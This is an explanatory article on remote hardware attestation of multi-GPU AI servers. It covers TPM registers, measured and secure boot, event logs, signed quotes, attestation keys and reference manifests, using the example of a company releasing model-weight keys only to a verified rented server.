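# Hardware attestation of AI servers with TPM registers and GPU topology records

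## What is hardware attestation of an AI server?

In hardware attestation, a computer produces signed evidence of the firmware, software and devices it started with, so that a remote party can decide whether to trust it. Firmware is the software that ships inside a piece of hardware and operates it. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind much of this technology, defines attestation in its specification *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) as a process that determines that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is running known software without unauthorised modifications.

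The technique also applies to machines other than AI servers. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force approved for publication, gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. An AI server poses the same problem but has more parts, because its main processor sends the heavy arithmetic to several GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run large neural networks). The model itself is often the thing worth stealing.

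### A rented server and a withheld key

Suppose a company wants to run a language model it has trained on a rented eight-GPU server in someone else's data centre. It has to send the server the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. So the company encrypts the weights before sending them, and releases the decryption key only if the server proves what it booted. Birkholz and colleagues list almost the same arrangement among their use cases, and they note that the attacker may be the customer who bought the device.

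The proof begins with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number (256 bits for the common SHA-256), also called a hash. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one bit yields a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before the machine uses it. If the company knows the hash of the operating system it approved and the server reports a matching measurement, then the server loaded exactly that operating system, provided the report is true.

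That proviso is why the report carries a digital signature. A security chip in the server signs the measurements with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. The company also needs to know that the key sits in a real chip and not on a fraudster's laptop, so the chip's manufacturer supplies a certificate, which is its signature over the chip's public key. The company includes a nonce, a fresh random number, in its request, and the chip signs that too, which stops anyone from replaying an old report. Under a definition from the US standards agency NIST, which the Trusted Computing Group (2024) quotes, the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. Both checks are needed because a valid signature can cover the hash of a malicious operating system.

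The signed measurements are the evidence. The reference values are the measurements that the company will accept. The server's maker publishes some of these for its firmware, and the company computes others for the operating system it built. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence against the reference values and a policy. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. Here it is the company's key server, which releases or withholds the key. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. If the company instead uses a verification service run by a chip vendor, it has to trust that service as well.

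A policy can do more than check evidence against a list of exact values. It might accept any firmware above a certain version, or refuse a machine whose evidence contains something unexpected, such as the Trusted Computing Group framework's example of a pluggable storage device that no reference value covers. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, in supercomputers that have almost no slack for missing parts. The same essay points out that a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log nobody reads; in the rental case, withholding the key enforces the result.

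### The first link in the chain

If each program must be measured before it runs, something has to measure the first one. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with three layers. Start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Measurement has to come first because a malicious bootloader that was already running could report a false hash of itself. For the same reason, the bootloader must not be able to alter the record of its own measurement.

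Nothing in this sequence measures the read-only code. That code is a root of trust, a component that the verifier has to assume behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. NIST's glossary entry *Hardware root of trust* describes such components as "inherently trusted". The assumption rests on the manufacturer's word and whatever evidence supports it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), still a draft for public comment, mentions design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security. The company can't check any of these remotely by repeating a computation.

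In most servers, a chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores the measurements and signs statements about them. Some processors provide the same functions in firmware. The TPM keeps boot measurements in registers that software can extend, combining each new measurement with the value already there, but cannot overwrite or clear. These registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. The Trusted Computing Group, a not-for-profit body whose members include chip and computer makers, writes the TPM standard. According to its *TPM 2.0 Library* page, the latest version is 185, of March 2026, while the edition adopted by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 11889, dates from 2015. The standard is called a library because it defines functions that separate specifications for PCs, embedded devices and other platforms draw on. Version 185's additions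 include a signature algorithm for attestation keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

A TPM records values that another component supplies, as Birkholz and colleagues stress, and does not inspect anything itself. The attesting unit is therefore the TPM together with that component. If the start-up code supplies a false hash, the TPM will store it and sign it with a valid signature. The TPM also runs its own firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), until a recent revision of the standard, users had no cryptographic way to prove which firmware version the TPM was running and could only assume that it was working correctly.

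### Many computers in one box

The rented server is closer to a small network of computers than to a single computer with one boot to check. The main processor starts from firmware on the motherboard, then loads an operating system and perhaps a hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. The processor, firmware, operating system and hypervisor together make up the host. The management controller is a small separate computer that lets the operator switch the server on, monitor its temperature and install new firmware, even while the host is off. Each of the eight GPUs runs its own firmware, as do the switch chips that connect the GPUs to one another. An eight-GPU server of NVIDIA's Hopper generation has four of these chips, which brings the total to fourteen parts with firmware, not counting the network cards, some of which have their own processor and operating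 system.

Checking one part of a server reveals little about the others, because a boot record contains only what was measured into it. If one GPU runs old firmware with a known security hole, every measurement of the host's operating system will still match its reference value. The parts can also interfere with each other. A compromised management controller may be able to replace the host's firmware, and a network card may be able to read the host's memory directly unless the host restricts it. A clean result for the host therefore gives less assurance when the state of the other parts is unknown.

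Birkholz and colleagues treat this as the problem of the composite device. Their example is a large router with several slots, each of which produces evidence about itself; a main slot collects the evidence and passes it on, and the verifier has to appraise every slot before it can trust the router. For the rented server, the verifier needs a host record, a signed report from each GPU, and some way of knowing that the reports come from the GPUs in this machine. The consortium acknowledges in its draft that some computing elements will be unable to attest, so the evidence will have gaps. Sun and Lebedev (2026), writing for the network equipment maker Arista, describe data-centre switches with their own TPMs, so the network around the server can have boot records too.

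### Recording, refusing and shielding

Secure boot and measured boot both operate while a machine starts. Secure boot checks each component against a policy, typically by looking for an approved signature, and refuses to run one that fails. Measured boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, records the next component's hash in a trusted place such as a TPM, without judging the component. A machine with only measured boot could end up in any state, according to *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, an older textbook excerpt from Safari Books Online, but the record will show which state it reached.

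If an intruder installs an unsigned bootloader on the rented server, secure boot stops the machine. Measured boot lets it start, but the hash doesn't match, so the company withholds its key. If the intruder instead installs an old, properly signed bootloader with a known flaw, secure boot accepts it unless someone has revoked that version, but the measurement still identifies the exact file. Secure boot also makes its decision locally, so a remote company needs the measured record to tell whether it was switched on. *Measured Boot*, from the documentation of the open-source Slim Bootloader, recommends using both. That seems right, because secure boot keeps bad code from running, and adding measured boot lets a remote party find out what did run.

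Once the weights arrive, they need isolation, which neither mechanism provides. In current servers, this mainly comes from confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Without isolation, the company could confirm that the server booted an approved system and send the key, only for an administrator to read the weights out of memory. Attestation is still necessary, because the company otherwise can't tell whether the memory protection is on or whether a real processor sent the reply. On an AI server, the protection must also cover the GPUs, because the model's data moves on to them, as the Trusted Computing Group's essay on AI also notes.

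### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A listener told that a server "passed attestation" may take this to mean that the machine is genuine, that it booted approved software, that it is running that software now, or that the software behaves well. The consortium's definition quoted at the start combines the first three. Each claim needs different evidence, and a server can satisfy one but fail the next.

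The manufacturer's certificate is the evidence that the machine is genuine, which helps against counterfeit parts. The consortium's essay lists three things a cloud operator wants to know about hardware: whether an approved vendor made it, whether it passed through the supply chain as expected, and whether it is in the intended data centre. The certificate addresses only the first. The other two depend on the operator's own records, which a customer has to trust or find another way to check.

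The evidence is strongest for the claim that the server booted approved software, which measurements and reference values support directly. However, this claim covers only the time of boot. If the rented server booted five weeks ago and an intruder has since exploited a bug in the running kernel, the boot measurements will still match the reference values. The nonce does not help, because it shows that the signature is new but not how old the measurements are. The Trusted Computing Group's framework defines evidence as stale as soon as the state it describes has changed, and its remedy is to measure again. But re-measuring requires a component that can still be trusted, and a compromised host may not have one.

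A hash identifies a file but does not show that the software behaves well. The consortium's essay says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit, or to publication of the software where others can inspect it, backed by a transparency log (a public record that nobody can quietly rewrite). It adds that even the log does not guarantee that anyone looked. That admission deserves some weight because the consortium exists to promote attestation. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* says that someone who uses another party's machine trusts that party both to measure correctly and to have built something worth trusting. The company in the example can reduce the second dependence by building its own operating system image, but it did not write the firmware of the GPUs or the management controller and usually cannot read it.

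### Three attackers

How much the evidence is worth depends on who is trying to defeat it, and three cases need separate treatment.

One type of attacker controls the host software, and may be an intruder who has gained administrator rights remotely or a dishonest employee with a login. This attacker can replace the operating system, read ordinary memory and choose which messages leave the machine, but cannot open the case or extract the private key from a sound TPM. Measured boot should reveal a replaced operating system, and a confidential virtual machine should prevent the attacker from reading the weights. According to the consortium's essay, a malicious host may still infer things about a protected workload through side channels, indirect leaks such as timing.

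Another attacker, such as a technician, a thief or someone in the supply chain, has physical access to the server. Against this attacker, a verifier can no longer assume that chips keep their keys secret or that the wires between them carry what the sender put on them. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession allows a number of attacks, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but refuse an identical device that belongs to somebody else, as a rented server does.

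The server's owner may want to deceive outsiders, and it has the software, the hardware, the building and as much time as it needs. In the rental case, the outsider is the company. It could also be a government that wants to know what a foreign data centre is computing, in which case the suspect software may be the owner's own, with no outside customer to protect. Some owners may act under pressure. The consortium's essay considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, and concludes that opaque hashes offer no meaningful assurance in that situation, because the provider can endorse the compromised version as the approved one. An owner can mislead without forging anything, by presenting a machine that passes every check and doing the work in question on another machine that nobody has asked about.

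## How do the TPM's registers record a boot?

The TPM keeps its record of a boot in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A typical TPM has 24 of them, numbered 0 to 23, and each holds a single hash. A server may measure more than a hundred items while it starts, so one register usually has to absorb many measurements. Software adds each of them through an operation called extend:

PCR(new) = H(PCR(old) || measurement)

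Here H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM takes the 32 bytes already in the register, appends the 32-byte measurement, hashes all 64 bytes and replaces the old value with the 32-byte result. The register stays the same size, but its value depends on every measurement added since the last reset.

### A toy register

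A much weaker function shows how this works with small numbers. Let H(p, m) = (31p + m) mod 997, where p is the register's old value, m is the measurement, and "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. The register starts at 0. Suppose the firmware has measurement 12, the bootloader 45 and the kernel 7. After the firmware, the register holds 12. After the bootloader, it holds 31 × 12 + 45 = 417. After the kernel, it holds 970, which is the remainder when 31 × 417 + 7 = 12,934 is divided by 997.

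| Order of events | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 45, 7 | 12 | 417 | 970 |
| 45, 12, 7 | 45 | 410 | 753 |

Recording the same three measurements in a different order produces a different final value, because each step treats the register's old value differently from the new measurement. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the standard for what PC firmware should measure, moving an adapter card to another slot may change the order in which the firmware measures the cards' drivers. The register can then end at a different value even though the drivers are unchanged. Firmware therefore has to keep the order constant from one boot to the next.

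Unlike SHA-256, the toy function is easy to run backwards. Suppose an intruder installs a bootloader whose measurement is 99 instead of 45. The register now ends at 650, so a verifier expecting 970 detects the change. But the intruder can work out by subtraction that one more measurement, 760, would bring the register from 650 to 970. With SHA-256, the intruder would need an input that both begins with the register's current value and hashes to the wanted one, and there is no known method better than guessing among about 2^256 possibilities. Software can therefore add measurements to a register, but it cannot bring the register to a value of its choice.

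A malicious program therefore cannot erase its own measurement once an earlier program has recorded it, and can only add false measurements afterwards. The Trusted Computing Group applies this to machines that try several boot devices in turn. A malicious loader on the first device could add events that make it look as if it had failed to start, so a verifier should not ignore code from boot attempts that apparently failed.

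### From the first firmware to the kernel

Modern servers start from firmware that follows the UEFI standard, the successor to the BIOS. The open-source project TianoCore develops EDK II, a code base for such firmware. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* describes what each firmware module measures. *PCR Boot Events*, from the documentation of the open-source networking project strongSwan, lists all 136 measurements from one boot of an Ubuntu Linux machine with an Intel processor. The machine is not an AI server, but a Linux server with UEFI firmware can boot through the same programs.

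On Intel machines with Boot Guard, the processor first runs a small module of code that can measure the maker's first firmware code into PCR 0 before that firmware runs. In strongSwan's log, this first measurement is labeled "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM", where S-CRTM is the standard's name for the first firmware code. That code then measures the rest of the firmware into the same register. At this point the log lists a version identifier and three blocks of firmware.

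The main firmware now takes over the measuring. It records in PCR 7 whether secure boot is on, which keys control it, and which signatures it approves or forbids. It puts its own settings and the list of boot options into PCR 1. Any drivers that it loads from add-in cards go into PCR 2, and the Ubuntu machine recorded nine there. The Trusted Computing Group also requires the firmware to look for a separate computer such as a server's management controller and record its presence in PCR 0. If the controller's code may affect trust in the host, and something other than the host's firmware can update it, a measurement of that code belongs in PCR 2. The firmware can also log what GPUs report about their own firmware.

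The firmware extends a fixed value called a separator, normally the hash of four zero bytes, into PCRs 0 to 6 before it first tries to start an operating system. PCR 7 gets one somewhat earlier. The separator marks where the firmware gives up control. Later software can still extend these registers, but its additions come after the separator and cannot be mistaken for the firmware's. On the Ubuntu machine, PCRs 3 and 6 received only a separator, and strongSwan shows both ending at the same value.

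For the rest of the boot, each program measures the next one before starting it. The firmware starts shim, a small signed program that lets Linux distributions work with secure boot. Shim starts the bootloader, commonly GRUB, and GRUB starts the kernel. All three hashes go into PCR 4, and the certificates used to verify the programs go into PCR 7. GRUB also measures its commands into PCR 8 and the files it reads into PCR 9, which together account for 78 of the 136 measurements on this machine. These include the kernel's command line, which can switch security features off, and the initial ramdisk, a small file system that the kernel uses while starting. They also include the colours of the boot menu, so changing a colour changes PCR 8. Once the kernel runs, Linux can continue measuring files into PCR 10.

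The InfiniBand switches that connect the servers of a GPU cluster can record their boot through the same relay, according to NVIDIA's manual for its NVOS switch software. The UEFI firmware measures itself into PCR 0. In PCR 4, the firmware records shim, shim records GRUB, and GRUB records the kernel image. PCR 7 holds the certificates that secure boot used. The registers hold 48-byte SHA-384 hashes. The manual lists only these three registers, which cover the code that ran. It does not list the firmware settings or the kernel's command line, which the Ubuntu machine recorded in PCRs 1 and 8.

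### What goes into each register

The register allocation below comes from the Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile. The latest version on the group's document page is 1.06, revision 52, from December 2023. The profile is written for PCs, but it covers several server parts by name. TianoCore applies the same allocation to servers, with an extra entry in PCR 1 for the processors' physical locations.

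| PCR | Contents | A change that alters it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First firmware code, the rest of the maker's firmware, and drivers built into it | Firmware update |
| 1 | Configuration of the host | New boot order or firmware setting |
| 2 | Code of UEFI drivers and applications from other sources, such as add-in cards | New card with a boot driver |
| 3 | Configuration and data for the code in PCR 2 | Different disk arrangement in a RAID controller |
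| 4 | Boot manager code and boot attempts | New bootloader |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration and the disk's partition table | Repartitioned boot disk |
| 6 | Whatever the machine's manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure boot policy | Secure boot switched off, or a newly forbidden signature |

TianoCore's rule of thumb is that even-numbered PCRs record measurements of code and odd-numbered PCRs record measurements of configuration, except for PCR 6. Older tables still in circulation assign PCR 6 to wake-up events and PCR 7 to the manufacturer. These assignments date from the BIOS era, so a policy that relies on them will be wrong for a modern machine.

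The profile leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system, so their contents depend on convention. On the Ubuntu machine, PCRs 8, 9 and 10 held the GRUB and kernel records, PCR 14 was used for shim's list of extra keys approved by the machine's owner, and the other four stayed at zero. PCR 16 is for debugging and PCR 23 is for applications. PCRs 17 to 22 are for a second kind of start-up measurement, the dynamic launch, explained later in this section.

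The TPM divides measurements among 24 registers to support sealing, in which it encrypts a secret and releases it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Because a single register can combine many measurements, attestation alone would need only a few registers, according to the Trusted Computing Group. With sealing, an administrator can tie a disk key to PCR 0 and leave out PCR 4, so that the key remains available after a bootloader update but not after a firmware change.

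The Trusted Computing Group bars clocks and fan speeds from the registers because they would change the values at every boot, and serial numbers because they would give each machine in a uniform fleet its own values. Two servers of the same model with the same settings should therefore have matching PCRs, which identify a configuration but not an individual machine. Version 1.06 provides an optional place for serial numbers and device certificates in the TPM's permanent memory, which firmware extends in much the same way as the PCRs. Firmware should also record a table of attached devices in PCR 1, but each manufacturer chooses the format, so a verifier has to find out how to read it.

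Another limit of the profile matters for machines with many add-in cards. An operator may be able to update the components measured into PCRs 2 and 3 while the operating system is running. The two registers would then hold measurements of the old firmware until the next boot.

### Hash banks and the event log

A TPM can keep several copies of its registers, called banks, one for each hash function it has enabled. One machine might have a SHA-1 bank for old software and a SHA-256 bank for everything else. The Trusted Computing Group requires firmware to extend every active bank with every measurement, because if firmware filled only the SHA-256 bank, the SHA-1 registers would still hold their starting values when the operating system took over. Malicious software could then write a complete false history into them.

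A final PCR value can't be used for diagnosis because nobody can recover the measurements from it. The firmware therefore keeps an event log in ordinary memory, with one entry for each measurement. Each entry gives the register's number, the type of event, the hash for each bank, some data about the event, and the length of that data. A separator entry for a machine with SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks takes 76 bytes. The first entry in the log identifies the format and the hash functions. That entry and a few others are informational, and the firmware does not extend them into any register. strongSwan's log opens with three informational entries.

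The host's software can edit this log freely, but a verifier can detect changes to the measurements by checking them against the registers. In the toy example with the malicious bootloader, the register ended at 650. If the intruder rewrites the log to list 12, 45 and 7, a verifier who repeats the calculation gets 970, but the TPM will sign only 650. Deleting the log does not help either, because the verifier then has an unexplained value and no reason to accept it. The Trusted Computing Group therefore treats the registers as the check on the log.

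That reasoning applies to the hashes but not to everything recorded beside them. A separator's hash covers the data in its log entry, so a verifier can recompute it, but a program's hash covers the program itself, and the entry's data only gives details such as where the program came from on disk. An intruder could alter those details, or the informational entries, and the log would still match the registers. The Trusted Computing Group has added an optional safeguard, a hash of the log stored in the TPM's permanent memory. The firmware should write and lock one such hash before it runs any third-party code, then write another before it hands over to the operating system. On machines without this feature, a verifier should treat the unprotected data as hints and base its decision on the hashes.

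The operating system may request the log from the firmware while measurements are still in progress, in which case its copy will lack the last entries. The firmware puts those entries in a second list. If software reads only the first copy, the log will not match the registers even though the full log is valid.

### Resets and localities

If running software could reset PCR 0 to its starting value, it could then extend the register with the published measurements of a clean boot, in order, and produce the expected value whatever had actually booted. PCRs 0 to 15 therefore reset only when the host does. The Trusted Computing Group requires that a restart of the host always resets the TPM and that nothing resets the TPM alone. This depends on the electrical connection between the host and the TPM, which someone who can open the case may be able to tamper with.

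If the first firmware code fails to start the TPM, later software might start it and fill the empty registers with false values, the same danger as when a TPM loses its measurements. To prevent this, the Trusted Computing Group wants the firmware to make the TPM unreachable until the next power cycle, or to disable or restart the machine, unless the TPM has failed and no longer accepts commands. If the TPM works but the firmware can't take a measurement, the firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with an error value that no healthy boot produces. If the owner tells the firmware to hide the TPM, the firmware still extends separators into those registers to guard against false values.

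Other registers have looser rules. Any software on the host can reset PCRs 16 and 23 at any time, so their values are not evidence of how the machine booted. For the rest, whether a command can reset a register depends on the command's locality, an access level determined by the memory address at which it reaches the TPM. There are five localities. Boot firmware, the operating system and applications normally use locality 0, more privileged software can use 1 to 3, and locality 4 is only for trusted hardware. Only locality 4 can reset PCR 17, and even an administrator's software should not be able to reach it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the TPM does not enforce these restrictions on who uses which locality. It accepts a command at whichever locality it arrives, so the hardware that controls the channel has to keep the wrong software out. The detailed rules are in the group's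 companion document, the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*, now at version 1.07.

Locality can also change the starting value of PCR 0, which is 4 instead of 0 when hardware makes the first measurement from locality 4. A verifier who assumes 0 will not reproduce the register's value, so an informational entry in the log records the locality.

### Static and dynamic roots of trust

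The measurements described so far belong to the static root of trust for measurement, the chain that begins when the machine resets and covers whatever ran afterwards. The chain's length is a weakness because a verifier who wants to know which kernel is running must also assess the firmware, card drivers and bootloader, any of which could have interfered with what ran next.

A dynamic root of trust for measurement starts a new chain of measurements on a machine that is already running. In Intel's version, the operating system executes a special processor instruction, which makes the hardware reset PCRs 17 to 22 to zero and measure a module signed by the chipset's maker into PCR 17. This module then measures the new kernel or hypervisor before starting it. Before a dynamic launch, these registers hold all ones, as in strongSwan's example. Ordinary software can't reset PCR 17, so it can't fake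 a launch by extending the right values into that register.

In principle this lets a verifier judge the new kernel without judging the firmware that ran before it. The Trusted Computing Group describes the two chains as architecturally separate, sharing only the TPM. But it allows particular machines to make one chain depend on the other, and says the platform certificate, the maker's signed description of the machine, should then disclose the dependence. It also accepts that trust in the whole machine may rest on both chains. That seems realistic for an AI server, because a dynamic launch provides no evidence about card firmware or the management controller, which keep running throughout.

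### The code that measures first

All these registers depend on a root of trust, the first measuring code, which a verifier has to assume is honest. The Trusted Computing Group allows this code to measure itself or hardware to measure it earlier in the boot. A self-measurement is little more than an unverified statement of the code's identity. Boot Guard improves on this by having a separate module examine the firmware, but TianoCore notes that under some policies the module only checks the firmware against a hash that the maker stored in advance, and leaves the firmware to record that hash in the TPM. Under any of these policies, the verifier still has to trust the processor and the module it runs first.

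The defence is to make the first code that runs hard to change. The Trusted Computing Group requires that only a method the manufacturer controls can change it. If an attacker replaces it anyway, through a flaw in the update process or by rewriting the chip that stores it, the registers give no further protection. On the toy machine, the replaced firmware would extend 12 as its own measurement, start the malicious bootloader, and still extend 45 and 7. The register would end at 970, and the TPM would sign that value.

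## How does a verifier turn a signed quote into a decision?

A TPM signs whatever values its registers hold, good or bad, so the rented server's verifier must work out which chip signed, when it signed, which boot events produced the signed values, and whether the company accepts those events. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes this process for routers and switches, and most of it also applies to servers.

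The machine enrols once, when the verifier links a signing key to the machine's TPM. For each check after that, the verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM answers with a quote, a signed statement that covers the nonce and the values of those registers, and the host sends the event log with it. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register values from the log, compares the log's entries with reference values, and applies its policy to anything that doesn't match. The result goes to the relying party.

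### Two keys in one chip

The endorsement key (EK) is a key pair that identifies one TPM. The chip's maker sets it up in the factory and issues a certificate for the public half. The private half never leaves the chip. The attestation key (AK) is a second key pair that the TPM generates internally and uses to sign quotes.

A TPM signs quotes with an attestation key instead of its endorsement key. According to a TPM tutorial hosted at broken-by-design.fr, the Trusted Computing Group's specifications only require endorsement keys to decrypt, and most of them cannot sign. Using a separate key for quotes also prevents forgery. Fedorkow and colleagues explain that a key that proves a device's identity must sign any challenge that arrives, so a compromised host could write a false quote and submit it as a challenge. An attestation key is restricted, which means the TPM uses it to sign statements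 it composed itself and refuses to sign outside data that could pass for one. Separate keys also help privacy, because an owner can use a different attestation key with each party instead of showing them all the same permanent identity.

The maker's certificate vouches only for the endorsement key, however. A fraudster could generate a key pair on a laptop, call it an attestation key, and send it in with a certificate copied from a real chip. The verifier can detect this with a procedure called credential activation. Armada's *Hardware Attestation*, the documentation for a system that manages data-centre servers, describes it in these steps:

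1. The verifier checks that the endorsement key's certificate leads back to a TPM manufacturer.
2. It picks a random 32-byte secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, tying the encrypted message to the attestation key's name. The name is a hash of that key's public half and its properties.
3. The host passes the message to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it with the private endorsement key and releases the secret only if the named attestation key is loaded in the same chip.
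4. The host returns the secret to the verifier.

The fraudster's laptop can't decrypt the message. If the fraudster forwards it to the real chip, the chip won't release the secret because it doesn't hold the key named in the message. The verifier should also read the properties that the name covers to confirm that the attestation key is restricted and cannot leave the TPM.

For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues have the manufacturer do this in the factory. Each device ships with two certificates, one for its identity key and one for its attestation key, issued by the same authority and carrying the same serial number. The verifier compares the certificates and treats a mismatch as a sign that the quote may come from a different machine. Neither method proves which chassis the TPM is in. If a thief moves a TPM with valid keys into a counterfeit device, the verifier may be unable to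 distinguish the counterfeit from the original, so Fedorkow and colleagues ask owners to protect their devices physically.

### What the signature covers

The TPM 2.0 standard fixes the layout of a quote, and each field closes off a particular mistake or deception.

| Field | Contents | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | A constant that opens every statement the TPM composes | A false quote that host software wrote and asked the TPM to sign |
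| Type | The kind of statement, here a quote | Another signed TPM statement passed off as a quote |
| Signer | The name of the signing key | A quote credited to the wrong key |
| Extra data | The verifier's nonce | Replay of an old quote |
| Clock | The TPM's running time, with a flag for whether it may have slipped back | Quotes presented in the wrong order |
| Reset count | How many times the TPM has fully reset | An unnoticed reboot between two quotes |
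| Restart count | Interruptions since the last reset, such as sleep or a dynamic launch | An unnoticed interruption of that kind |
| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | An outdated TPM, if its firmware reports honestly |
| Register selection | Which PCRs the quote covers, and in which hash banks | A host that leaves out an inconvenient register |
| PCR digest | One hash over all the selected registers | Altered register values |

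The quote holds only a hash of the selected registers, so the host has to send the values separately. Armada's verifier, which asks for PCRs 0 to 11, hashes the values it receives and compares the result with the digest in the quote.

A verifier that checks the same machine repeatedly can use the reset count to detect boots it missed. Suppose the company's first quote shows a count of 41. Overnight, the owner restarts the server into different software, then restarts it again into the approved system. The next morning the registers hold the approved values and the nonce is correct, but the count is 43. One restart would have made it 42, so the server went through a boot that the company never checked. The company can't tell from the count what ran during that boot, but it can refuse to release more keys until it gets an explanation.

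The firmware version is less trustworthy than the other fields because the TPM's own firmware supplies it. A verifier can use it to detect firmware that is outdated but not malicious, since malicious firmware may report a false version.

### Replaying the log

Fedorkow and colleagues list the grounds for distrusting a device: a bad signature, a wrong nonce, a log that doesn't reproduce the signed values, log entries that don't match known-good values or the policy, and evidence that arrives too long after the request. The verifier needs to confirm that the log reproduces the signed values before it evaluates the entries, because the host's software could have forged them.

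In the toy example from the previous section, suppose the company receives a valid quote for 970 and a log that lists 12, 45 and 7. It replays the log, gets 970, and then looks up the entries, finding that 12 is the approved firmware, 45 the approved bootloader and 7 the approved kernel. Now suppose the malicious bootloader, 99, has run and the host sends a truthful log of 12, 99 and 7. The replay gives 650, which is also the quoted value. This match shows that the log is authentic, but the server still fails because 99 matches no reference value.

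Intel's documentation for its verification service describes the same sequence. If the replay fails, the service returns an error. If it succeeds, a customer can require that secure boot was on without listing acceptable values for PCR 7. The log entry for that setting can be trusted because its hash covers the setting itself. A careful verifier recomputes the hash from the logged setting before relying on the setting.

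A replay can show that the log accounts for the registers, but it can't show that the boot software measured everything it should have. If a program skips a measurement, both the log and the registers lack it, so they still match. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) examined how real systems use the TPM by running them in virtual machines, with a relay between each machine and its software TPM. The relay captured every command, so the record of measurements didn't depend on the log. The tests covered Linux systems from 2020 to 2025 with versions 245 to 258 of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions. They found no single pattern of TPM use, and some behaviour had changed without being documented. In some systems, inconsistent measurements of systemd's own services made reliable remote attestation impossible. A company that builds its own operating system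 image should therefore test what the image measures, over several boots, before it writes a policy.

### Why lists of final values go out of date

A verifier can skip the log if it already has a known good final value for the register. This is the strictest policy, but the check fails after any change to the machine. Suppose the server's maker releases firmware with the measurement 13 instead of 12. The bootloader and kernel stay the same, but the toy register now passes through 13 and 448 and ends at 934. A company that accepts only 970 will reject the updated server. If its policy covers log entries instead, the company only has to add 13 to its approved firmware measurements.

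As a fleet grows, a policy over register values needs many more approved entries than a policy over log entries. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, considers a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial ramdisks. These give 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of register values for one hardware model, and 360 for five models. A policy over log entries needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved items for one model. The figure of 72 somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a verifier could keep a separate list for each register, and the firmware goes into a different register from the kernel. But the bootloader and kernel commonly share PCR 4, so their versions still produce eight valid values for that register.

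Changes to settings cause the same problem as updates. For example, a new boot order changes PCR 1. The order of measurements can also vary. Unmitigated Risk quotes a Trusted Computing Group specification that describes operating system boot code as usually non-deterministic, so a single known-good value may never exist. Fedorkow and colleagues are more optimistic about early boot. They point out that firmware, bootloader and kernel run once, in a known sequence, so the vendor should have one correct value for each register. Their example is a router whose maker controls all its software. An AI server combines firmware, cards and an operating system from several suppliers, and its owner can change the settings, so probably only a few of its registers have a single correct value. According to both sources, later measurements, such as the files that Linux records while running, need a log.

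According to Unmitigated Risk, the attestation services of Intel, Google Cloud and Azure check properties of the log instead of literal register values. This makes updates easier, but the verifier needs software that can interpret each vendor's log. For a block of firmware, the log entry often contains only a memory address and a size. Dell extends configuration data into PCR 6 in an undocumented format, and Intel discloses some Boot Guard measurement methods only under a confidentiality agreement. The verifier can still match the hash of such an entry against one it has recorded before, but it can't independently calculate the expected hash.

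### Where reference values come from

The comparisons so far assume that the correct reference values are known. The easiest way to get them is to boot one machine that seems clean, record its measurements, and use them for the rest of the fleet. tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019) recommended this for data centres in which many nodes share the same hardware and software. But the recording captures whatever that machine booted. If somebody tampered with its firmware before delivery, the measurement of the tampered firmware becomes the reference value, and every server with the same firmware passes.

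A better source is the organisation that built the firmware, which can compute the hashes from its own files. It publishes them in a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed list of expected measurements for a particular release. The Trusted Computing Group defines a manifest format for PC and server firmware, for use with the event log. Because the manifest is signed, a verifier can accept it from anywhere, including the server being checked. Fedorkow and colleagues consider this convenient for equipment without internet access, but warn that the signature does not protect against an insider who alters the software before the vendor computes the hashes.

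*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a more general format, CoRIM, which suits machines with parts from many suppliers. Each supplier describes only the component it knows best, and the verifier combines the descriptions. A CoRIM can identify a component by class, meaning every unit of that type, or by instance, such as by serial number. According to the Trusted Computing Group's draft framework, one manifest that uses only class identifiers can match a whole product family. A manifest can also set a minimum security version instead of an exact one, describe states that the verifier should reject, and carry an expiry date.

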